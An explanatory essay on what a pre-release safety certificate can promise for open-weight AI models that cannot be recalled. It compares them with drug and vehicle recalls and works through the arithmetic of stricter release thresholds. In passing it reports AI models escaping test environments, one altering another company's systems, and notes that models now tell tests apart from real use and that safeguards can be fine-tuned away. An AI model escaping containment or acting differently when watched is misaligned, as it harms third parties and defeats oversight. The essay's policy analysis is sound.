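# What a safety certificate can mean for an open-weight AI model that cannot be recalled

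## What an open-weight release is and why it cannot be recalled

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its learned parameters) are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Well-known families include Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Companies also commonly offer models by hosting them, which means they keep the weights on their own servers and users send and receive text through a website or a programming interface (API). Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models work this way.

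A certificate is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a product met stated requirements when assessed. Drug and vehicle regulators rely on roughly similar approvals, but they also monitor the product in use and can halt its supply or have units recalled. Nobody can recall published weights. A certificate for an open-weight model is therefore a one-shot certificate, meaning that the issuer cannot correct, repair or retrieve the product after release, so any flaw the issuer missed stays in every copy.

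### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate a response to a prompt. Training adjusts them over an enormous number of examples until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that reported on widely available weights in 2024, describes them as encoding what a model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and some standard software can run the model on their own machine or a rented one without the developer knowing.

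An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few releases meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. The public can therefore inspect the weights, but usually not the data and code used to produce them.

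Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data. It adjusts weights that already work, so it needs far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. A typical use is teaching a model a language that its original training text lacked. The same procedure can also remove a model's safety behaviour, which creates a problem for a certifier.

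Developers build some safeguards into the weights, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards are outside the model. A filter is a separate program on the developer's server that screens each prompt and response, and the developer may also check identities, monitor for misuse and ban accounts. These outside safeguards aren't part of the weights file, so people who download it don't get them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but whoever downloads them decides whether to use it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters well worth publishing but trivial to disable.

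Safeguards in the weights stay with the model when it is copied. A model's tamper resistance is how well these safeguards survive fine-tuning and other changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so a developer can at most make the job onerous. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Keeping whole fields of science out of the training data seems to protect a model more durably than training it to refuse, although the evidence is mixed. An assessor who calls a model "tamper-resistant" tells the reader little without also stating how much data and fine-tuning an attacker would need to undo its safeguards.

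Hosted models have weaknesses too. Users "jailbreak" them by wording a prompt so that the model answers a request it should refuse, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models through the API. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses this similarity to argue that governments should treat both sorts of model alike. The attacks are similar, but the two sorts of model differ in how a company can respond. A company that catches someone misusing a hosted model can close the account, add a filter, or change the model for everybody.

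### A rollback and a release that allowed none

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with whatever they said) and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. It only had to make the change on its own servers, because users reached the model through them.

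In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, who contrast the model with GPT-4o, put its downloads at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The figure gives a sense of scale but doesn't count users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly. If gpt-oss-120b had shared GPT-4o's fault, which nobody is suggesting, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. It could not have altered or deleted the copies on other people's machines.

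The details of a second reversal, in 2026, are less clear. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive in mid-June that forced it to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, also reports that Anthropic shut down two models, but describes them as two versions of Mythos. By September Mozilla was listing Fable 5 with a price again, which suggests that at least one of the two had come back.

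This is enough to count as a reversal. It adds to the GPT-4o case because the pressure came from a government and the shutdown itself seems to have been reversible. It is weak evidence that anyone found and fixed a defect. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to question the basis for the restriction.

People use "recall" loosely, so it needs to be distinguished from withdrawal. Withdrawal means stopping further supply, which is partly possible for open weights. Hugging Face can take a model down. The NTIA points out that the largest models mostly run in commercial data centres, which legal orders can target, and MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach both Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is similarly hopeful about export controls, provided that governments apply them at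 the right chokepoints. A recall in the strict sense means retrieving or repairing the copies people already have, and no mechanism exists for that. People who have downloaded the weights can pass them on privately, and nobody keeps a list of who holds a copy. The French company Mistral AI even released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

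### Irreversible releases and irreversible harms

A release is irreversible when copies of the model persist whatever the developer does, while a harm is irreversible when nobody can undo the damage, as with a death or a leak of private records. Either can occur without the other, so an irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm.

MacCarthy describes two incidents that show the difference between controlling a model and undoing harm it has caused. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the testing contractor had misconfigured something, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta still had full control of the model, but that control did not undo the intrusion. Copies of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, will be around indefinitely. It also escaped its test environment,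 according to cybersecurity researchers, but it did not break into any third party's site.

What a rollback buys is a limit on time. Suppose a flaw does harm at a steady rate of *h* per month. If the developer of a hosted model finds and fixes the flaw after *t* months, the total harm is *h* × *t*. For a published model the total is *h* × *L*, where *L* is the time for which people go on using unrepaired copies. The developer can shorten *t* by looking harder. It has very little hold over *L*. (Real harm does not arrive at a steady rate, of course, but the comparison survives that.)

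The inability to recall an open-weight model matters most when a flaw is discovered late and the damage builds gradually. It matters less for a single catastrophic misuse in the first week, because the developer of a hosted model might well have reacted too late to prevent that too. Anyone who issues a one-shot certificate should know which of these risks it is meant to address.

### What counts as a certificate

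Several other documents look like certificates, and readers often take them for certificates.

The most common form of safety assurance is a developer's own declaration. This may be a model card, which sets out a model's technical details, intended uses and test results, or a safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents can be careful and candid, but they are still the developer's account of its own product.

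A test report can come from an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and publishes its findings. The testers record what they did and what happened, but they may leave readers to decide whether the result is good enough. The issuer of a certificate makes that decision, using requirements set in advance, and is accountable for it.

A licence to sell is a legal permission, and selling without one is an offence. An authority might demand a certificate before it grants the licence, but it might also license a product with known dangers because it judges the benefits to be greater. A body with no legal powers can issue a certificate, and a developer can then publish its model without one. (Confusingly, "licence" is also the word for the terms of use that come with a set of weights. The NTIA notes that restrictions in those can be hard to enforce.)

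### The position in December 2026

No known body certifies open-weight models before release. An issuer would first need requirements to certify against, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

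The closest thing to an official check is the US government's voluntary pre-release review, which excludes open models. President Trump ordered the review on 2 June 2026, and officials explained the details to AI companies on 4 August. Developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the tests concern hacking ability. Ramkumar reports that the guidelines exempt US companies' open models, and that only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities would submit them. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also describes an exemption for US companies' open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials define a covered model as a closed-source one. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House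 AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also report that open models are exempt, citing three people familiar with the policy.

There is a lot of agreement, but much of it may come from the same few people at the same meeting. Outsiders cannot check the text, which the White House was still withholding on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

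The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. That change is unconfirmed, and even if it happens, the review will not produce a useful certificate, because it covers only one kind of risk and the public cannot see what a model has to do to pass.

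The models outside the review are not far behind the ones inside it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so the exclusion seems to let through the releases that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026).

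A common objection to reviewing open-weight models is that it would be pointless, because the assessor examines a model with its safeguards on and the people who pose a risk will run it with them off. MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, and that developers should not leave safeguards out just because they can be removed. This seems right as an argument for building safeguards. It is much less useful to the assessor, who has tested one set of weights and has to sign a claim about a model that other people will change.

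The issuer of a safety certificate for an open-weight model makes its claim once, before release, and there are at least four views of what it can truthfully promise. The issuer could demand much more evidence than it would for a product it can correct later. It could certify only that the safeguards withstand an attacker with a stated budget, or only that the release adds little to the risk from models already available. Or it could decline to issue a certificate because it concludes that no test supports one.

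## How drug and vehicle approval rely on correction after approval

Regulators accept that some of their approvals of drugs and vehicles will prove mistaken, because they can correct the mistakes later. The issuer of a safety certificate for an open-weight model cannot recall the model if the certificate proves wrong. The more the safety of drugs and cars comes from correction after approval rather than testing before it, the greater this disadvantage is.

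### How a drug gets its label

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. In the agency's outline, *The Drug Development Process*, the drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests that answer basic questions about safety. The company then tests it on people, usually starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with trials of several hundred to a few thousand patients.

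The company puts all the results into a new drug application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers consider whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the labelling is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug with consistent strength and purity.

Whether a drug counts as safe depends on its use. Reviewers will accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill. The label is therefore important, because it specifies for doctors who should take the drug, at what dose and with what precautions. It is also the part of the approval that the FDA can most easily change later.

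The FDA says in *Step 5*, its page on monitoring after approval, that it is impossible to have complete information about a drug's safety at the time of approval, and that the true picture develops over the months and years the drug is on the market.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in a proportion *p* of patients, and that one patient's reaction has no bearing on another's. The chance that a trial of *n* patients produces no cases at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

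(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This means that if none of *n* patients had the reaction, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

With 3,000 patients and no cases, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, a reaction at that rate would harm 10,000 of them. The true rate may well be lower, or zero, but the trial cannot show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, and few companies could recruit that many before any sales.

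Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that later patients resemble the ones in the trial. Trials often exclude people who are pregnant, very old or ill with something else, and many of them will take the drug once it is on sale. The assumption is much less realistic for AI models. An evaluator who gives a model 3,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answer can use the same formula, but the result applies only to users who choose their prompts as the evaluator did, whereas an attacker keeps trying prompts until one works.

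### Rofecoxib

Trials can also miss a harm that isn't rare. The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. A trial called VIGOR compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In late 2000 the investigators reported heart attacks in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. The trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. In April 2002 the FDA added the finding to the label, and sales continued.

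The trial that confirmed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk, APPROVe, was designed to test whether the drug stopped bowel polyps from coming back. Its 2,586 participants, who had all had polyps before, took either rofecoxib or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib and 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a difference of roughly one extra event for every 140 years of treatment. The gap became apparent only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval.

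Heart attacks are common among people old enough to need painkillers for arthritis, so a doctor who treats one has little reason to suspect the painkiller. Only a long trial with a proper comparison group could show that rofecoxib was causing extra heart attacks. The increase in risk was small, but many people took the drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet* that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If an AI model made a common crime such as fraud slightly more common, the increase would also be hard to detect, because so many cases happen anyway.

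### What regulators do once a drug is on sale

Postmarket surveillance of drugs starts with reports from doctors, patients and companies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes Europe's system in its overview, *Pharmacovigilance*. Reports of suspected side effects, from ordinary care and from clinical trials, go into a single database called EudraVigilance. The agency's safety committee checks these reports for signals (patterns that might point to a real effect) and can recommend action. Anyone can look up the number of reports about a centrally authorised medicine.

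A report of a drug reaction records a suspicion that the drug caused it, and many reactions are never reported. The reports alone don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. They are useful for identifying questions to investigate, but answering them usually takes a proper study.

The FDA therefore often makes further studies a condition of approval. It approved 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) between 2009 and 2012, and *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of them had at least one such requirement from the start. A requirement can be for something other than a new clinical study, such as finishing a trial that is already under way. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, which covers the same 110 products, found that for 37 of them the company had neither a requirement nor a commitment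 to run a new clinical study.

When the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can reword the label, issue a safety communication to doctors and the public, or add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. As a last resort, it can have the drug withdrawn.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) counted how often the FDA took the more serious of these steps. The study followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. New safety problems led to action on 71 of them, or 32%, and the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. The 123 actions included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals.

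In 120 of the 123 corrections, the FDA left the drug on sale and changed what doctors and patients were told about it. Corrections were about twice as frequent for drugs approved close to the agency's legal deadline, and for those on its accelerated route. That fits the idea that hurried approvals need more correction, although these drugs probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

A newer study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found a lower figure. The FDA had acted on 130 of the 560 new drugs and biologics it approved from 2001 to 2019, or 23.2%. The study also examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened the agency's post-approval powers had made a difference. The FDA acted within five years on 20.7% of products approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved after it, a gap that could be due to chance. Among products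 that the agency acted on within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. These results don't prove that newer drugs are safer, because both studies count regulatory actions and so miss harms that nobody has noticed.

### Vehicle approval in the European Union

Carmakers need type approval before they can sell a new design in the European Union. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a member state, and a designated laboratory tests vehicles representative of the type. Where the rules give a range of test conditions, the laboratory can choose any value in that range, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known setting. If the type passes, the authority issues a type-approval certificate. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, stating that the vehicle matches the approved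 type.

The authority keeps checking that production matches the approved design. It tests samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval, and it can withdraw the approval if they no longer match. This check is easier for open-weight models, because a short calculation called a checksum shows whether a downloaded file is identical to the one the assessor examined. But fine-tuning turns the file into a different product, and nobody has to submit the new version for approval.

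Each country also tests vehicles that are already on the market, using officials who must work separately from those who grant approvals. It must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country that registers two million vehicles a year needs to run only 50. The European Commission runs its own tests too, and cannot use the laboratory that did the original ones. It can test cars that people are already driving if the registered keeper agrees.

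The regulation also forbids manufacturers from designing vehicles to perform differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test. An AI model can also learn to behave differently under test, even if nobody designed it to.

If a vehicle on the market does not meet the rules, the manufacturer must immediately fix it, withdraw it or recall it. If the manufacturer does not, national authorities can ban sales or order the recall. They notify the other member states, and if nobody objects within a month, every member state must take similar measures. Owners get the repair free, and the manufacturer must refund those who have already paid for one, up to the cost of the official repair.

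EU type approvals normally have no fixed expiry date. The authority must check that a type still complies with all the relevant rules seven years after the last update to its approval file for cars and light vans, and after ten years for buses, lorries and trailers. The authority need not repeat the original tests. An approval becomes invalid if the type fails this check, if the manufacturer obtained the approval with falsified results, or if the type cannot meet new mandatory rules. Countries may still let a limited number of finished but unregistered cars onto the road for another 12 months. Losing the approval stops further cars of that type from entering traffic, but removing those already on the road takes a recall.

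### Recall without prior approval in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without approval from any authority, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The law bans the sale of vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration restated in the Federal Register (NHTSA, 2020). The agency has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968.

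NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so it depends heavily on recalls. Its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Manufacturers began most of these without pressure from the agency, but the 102 recalls it influenced covered about half the vehicles.

About three quarters of the recalled vehicles had a safety defect, and the rest failed to meet a federal standard. Even a flawless check against the written standards before sale would probably have missed most of the problems. Any certificate defined by stated requirements has the same limit, because a product can meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to write down.

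Manufacturers increasingly repair cars by sending them new software. In 2025, such updates were all or part of the remedy in recalls covering 4.4 million vehicles. The developer of a hosted model does much the same when it changes the model for everyone. This kind of repair depends on the car staying connected to its maker, and a downloaded weights file has no such connection.

Most recalls still require the owner to visit a garage, and many owners never do. For recalls begun in each year from 2014 to 2024, the average share of vehicles repaired ranged from 61.5% to 73.4%. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), the repair rate is around 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls as they age. Older cars change hands more often, and their owners return to the dealer less. NHTSA has no power to make owners get their cars repaired.

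Among recalls begun in 2021, the average repair rate was 61.5% for vehicles, but below 20% for tyres, for child seats and for other equipment. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to registration. States keep records of who owns each car, so manufacturers can write to the owners. There is no comparable register of child seat owners, or of people who have downloaded an AI model.

### The Takata recalls

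The recall of Takata airbags, the biggest in US history, shows how much a determined regulator can achieve. The airbags could explode and spray metal into the car, and the risk grew as they aged. In 2015 NHTSA took charge of the repairs and ordered manufacturers to speed them up and fix the most dangerous vehicles first. It appointed an independent monitor, and the campaign even sent people door to door. All 12 manufacturers with vehicles in the most urgent groups still missed the first deadline, at the end of 2017.

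Some owners were almost impossible to reach. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) describes a fatal crash in Kentucky involving a 2002 Honda Accord. Honda had recalled the car in 2011 and made more than 300 attempts to contact its owner, but the car was never repaired. Up to 30% of the vehicles in the Takata recalls were classed as unreachable, for reasons including export, theft and scrapping.

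NHTSA's *FCA Issues “Do Not Drive” Warning* attributes 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the US to defective Takata airbags, more than 67 million of which were recalled. Fiat Chrysler had replaced over 6.6 million inflators and still had about 225,000 vehicles to repair. Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* cites data from CARFAX, a vehicle-history company, showing that more than 4.8 million vehicles across all makes still needed repair, down from 6 million two years earlier.

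The airbag recall surely saved lives, since most of the affected airbags are no longer in use. But it took well over a decade, even with a register of owners, free repairs and an agency that could fine the companies involved.

### Three levers and a file that anyone can copy

Regulators of drugs and vehicles have three main ways to act after approval. They can stop new supply, have units in use retrieved or repaired, and warn users. Only the last two act directly on units that people already have.

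Correction after approval depends on somebody noticing the problem. Drug regulators have databases of side effects, and carmakers must record complaints. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their copies, so it may never hear of a harm. Outside research partly makes up for this, because any researcher can study published weights without asking permission. Such research helps to find flaws in the model, but is much less useful for learning how often people exploit them.

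**Stopping supply** works well for drugs because patients use them up. A patient whose drug is withdrawn has perhaps a few weeks of tablets left, so exposure ends soon after sales do. Cars last for many years, and stopping sales does nothing about those already on the road. A weights file lasts indefinitely and its holders can pass it on, so removing a model from the main download site only deters casual users and slows its spread. That may still be worthwhile in the first few days.

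Retrieving or repairing units requires a way to find them and owners who cooperate. Carmakers have the vehicle register, a network of dealers and, increasingly, a data connection to the car. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these, so publishing a corrected version amounts to a voluntary recall with no list of owners to notify. Many businesses will probably switch to the new version, since they don't want a faulty model either.

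**Warnings** carry over best to open-weight models. Anyone can publish a notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice, and download sites can display it next to the file. Nearly all the FDA actions that Downing and colleagues counted were warnings of some kind, but warnings can do less to prevent harm when they concern an open-weight model. A drug warning reaches doctors and pharmacists, who decide whether the patient gets the drug, and all of them want to avoid the harm. A warning that a model's safeguards are easy to remove also reaches, and helps, people who want to remove them.

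### How much correction achieves

Open-weight models should be compared with real recalls, which don't reach every faulty product. Suppose, as before, that a flaw does harm at a steady rate of *h*, this time per year. A model of car would stay on the road for 15 years, the recall begins after 3, and owners promptly have two thirds of the cars repaired. The total harm is 3*h* before the recall plus a third of 12*h* after it, or 7*h*. Without a recall it would be 15*h*. The recall therefore prevents slightly more than half the harm, and a slower one would prevent less.

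A recall also does not undo the harm that led to it. Merck's withdrawal of rofecoxib did nothing for people who had already had heart attacks, and the first serious correction for the drugs in Downing and colleagues' study typically came after four years of use. An approved product can do a lot of damage in that time. If a certifier rejects open-weight models simply because their flaws might injure people before anyone reacts, it is holding them to a standard that drugs and cars do not meet.

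The same calculation works for an open-weight model if we replace the share of cars repaired with the share of use that moves to a corrected version. That share could be high for an accidental flaw, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. Most users would be better off with the new version, just as drivers are better off with a safe airbag, so an open-weight model differs from a car only in degree.

Correction after release does little to prevent deliberate misuse of a model. Drivers get recalled cars repaired largely because they are the ones in danger, and even then about a third of the cars are not repaired. Someone who uses a model to attack other people is in no danger from it and has no reason to replace a version that works. Almost none of these copies get corrected, so a certificate that covers misuse has to be right on the day of release.

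## The case for demanding more evidence before release

The issuer of a one-shot certificate cannot correct a mistake after release, so on one view it should demand far more evidence beforehand. It could require a wide safety margin between a model's assessed risk and the level judged unacceptable. It could also insist on staged release, in which the developer starts with hosted access that it can revoke, widens that access in steps, and publishes the weights last.

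*Beyond the Binary* argues for a version of this view in which developers openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, so doubt counts against release. It adds that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is poor evidence of safety, because models keep getting more capable.

### How much more evidence

A simple model shows roughly how much stricter the issuer should be. Suppose an AI model brings a benefit worth *B* each year, and people will use it for *T* years. With probability *p*, the model is dangerous and also does harm worth *H* each year, where *H* is larger than *B*. If a recall is possible, it takes effect after *d* years and ends all use of the dangerous model.

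A safe model is worth *BT* in total. A dangerous one loses *H* − *B* each year until the recall. The expected value of releasing the model is therefore

(1 − *p*)*BT* − *p*(*H* − *B*)*d*

and the release breaks even when this equals zero, which happens when the odds of danger are

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *BT* / ((*H* − *B*)*d*)

Without a recall, the harm continues for all *T* years. Putting *T* in place of *d* makes it cancel, leaving

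*p*/(1 − *p*) = *B* / (*H* − *B*)

Take *B* = 1, *H* = 21, *T* = 10 and *d* = 0.5. With a recall after six months, the break-even odds are 10/(20 × 0.5), or 1 to 1, so releasing a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous would break even. Without a recall, the break-even odds are 1 to 20, so the tolerable chance of danger falls to about 4.8%. Losing the recall lowers the break-even odds by a factor of *T*/*d*, which is 20 here.

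That factor depends heavily on how quickly the recall would have happened and how many units it would have reached. Six months is quick, and few recalls reach every unit. In the study of new drugs by Downing and colleagues, the median time to the first serious correction was 4.2 years. If a recall reaches only two thirds of units, the remaining third stays in use to the end, so the effect is the same as a complete recall after about 3.7 years.

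| What happens if the model is dangerous | Equivalent years of full use | Tolerable chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Complete recall after 6 months | 0.5 | 50% |
| Recall after 6 months, reaching two thirds of units | 3.7 | 12% |
| Complete recall after 4.2 years | 4.2 | 11% |
| No recall | 10 | 4.8% |

Compared with having a recall like those in the middle rows, having no recall makes the required odds two to three times stricter. The difference is much larger when the comparison is with a hosted AI model, which its developer can roll back at once. A certifier who wants open-weight models to meet a far higher standard therefore has a better argument when comparing them with hosted models than with drugs.

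The tolerable chance of danger also determines how accurate a test must be. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. With the six-month recall, the release breaks even without any testing. Without a recall, the assessor must reduce the odds of danger to 1 to 20. If a test passes every safe model, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by the share of dangerous models the test misses, so the test can miss at most 5% of them. Two tests that each miss 20% would be enough if their misses were unrelated, because together they would miss 4%. But tests that make the same assumptions about how attackers behave will tend to miss the same models.

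None of these inputs is easy to estimate, and *H* matters most. If the yearly harm were 1,001 times the benefit, as it might be for a model that helped someone start an epidemic, the tolerable chance that the model is dangerous would be 0.1% without a recall. This calculation does not establish whether any test could support a figure that low.

### The value of waiting

A developer can delay release, but the break-even rule ignores this option and treats the choice as now or never. Delay has a value of its own when the decision is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored. If the planner expects to learn more later, development must do better than break even, because it gives up the chance to act on that information. Arrow and Fisher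 called this lost opportunity a quasi-option value. The result holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that the chance of danger is 4%, just inside the limit. Releasing the weights today is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 × 10, or 1.6. Suppose instead that the developer withholds the model from everyone for a year, during which further work reveals for certain whether it is dangerous. The developer then publishes the model only if it is safe, with nine useful years left. That plan is worth 0.96 × 9, or 8.64, which is more than five times the value of releasing today, even though releasing today passes the break-even test.

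A year of extra work can't establish for certain whether a model is dangerous. But at a 4% chance of danger, a year's delay is justified if the work would expose just over 2% of dangerous models, assuming it never condemns a safe one. At a 1% chance, release is already much more favorable, so the work would have to expose 44% of dangerous models to justify the same delay. Waiting is therefore most valuable for models near the limit, and only if the developer uses the time to learn more about whether the model is dangerous.

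Staged release means people lose less during the wait. The developer can offer hosted access in the meantime, which gives people much of the benefit and lets the developer shut the model down if something goes wrong. Some users get nothing from this, such as a hospital that can't send its records to an outside server, but the loss is smaller than if the model were unavailable to everyone.

### Lower limits for open weights

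Two Chinese documents from late 2026 are attempts to put a stricter standard into practice. One is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, and published in November. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted it from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the earlier procedures needed replacing because they rely on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

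Tse and colleagues conclude that assessors should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Published weights reach everybody at once, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can also strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download. The assessor should therefore consider what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than how it behaves on the day of release.

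The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Yellow-zone risks are tolerable only with extra measures. For a hosted model, these would include identity checks and filters, but those do not survive publication of the weights, so the framework offers staged release or access for vetted users instead. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are out, Tse and colleagues can only recommend action by others, such as the sites and companies that host copies.

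They also count society's ability to withstand harm, so the same model might be acceptable in a country with well-defended computer networks and unacceptable in one without them. That is sensible for a national regulator but awkward for a certificate issuer, because the model will cross borders. A certificate meant to hold everywhere would have to assume the conditions of the least prepared place where the model could do damage.

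The framework does not specify how much lower the limit should be, and recommends judging all these factors together. Some of its authors work for a company whose models it would cover. It is still the more demanding of the two documents in one respect, because it treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The next day *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the document had disappeared from the company's website. The article gave no reason for the removal and described the policy from copies that other people had saved. The policy is therefore good evidence of what DeepSeek considered workable, but weaker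 evidence of what it will do.

DeepSeek approves the publication of weights separately from hosting. It assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or shut down a model. For each risk, it compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns a tier. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, a model can be mediocre overall and still lead in one dangerous area, which a single overall score would hide.

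| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | A comparison with set red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A comparison with the red lines that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

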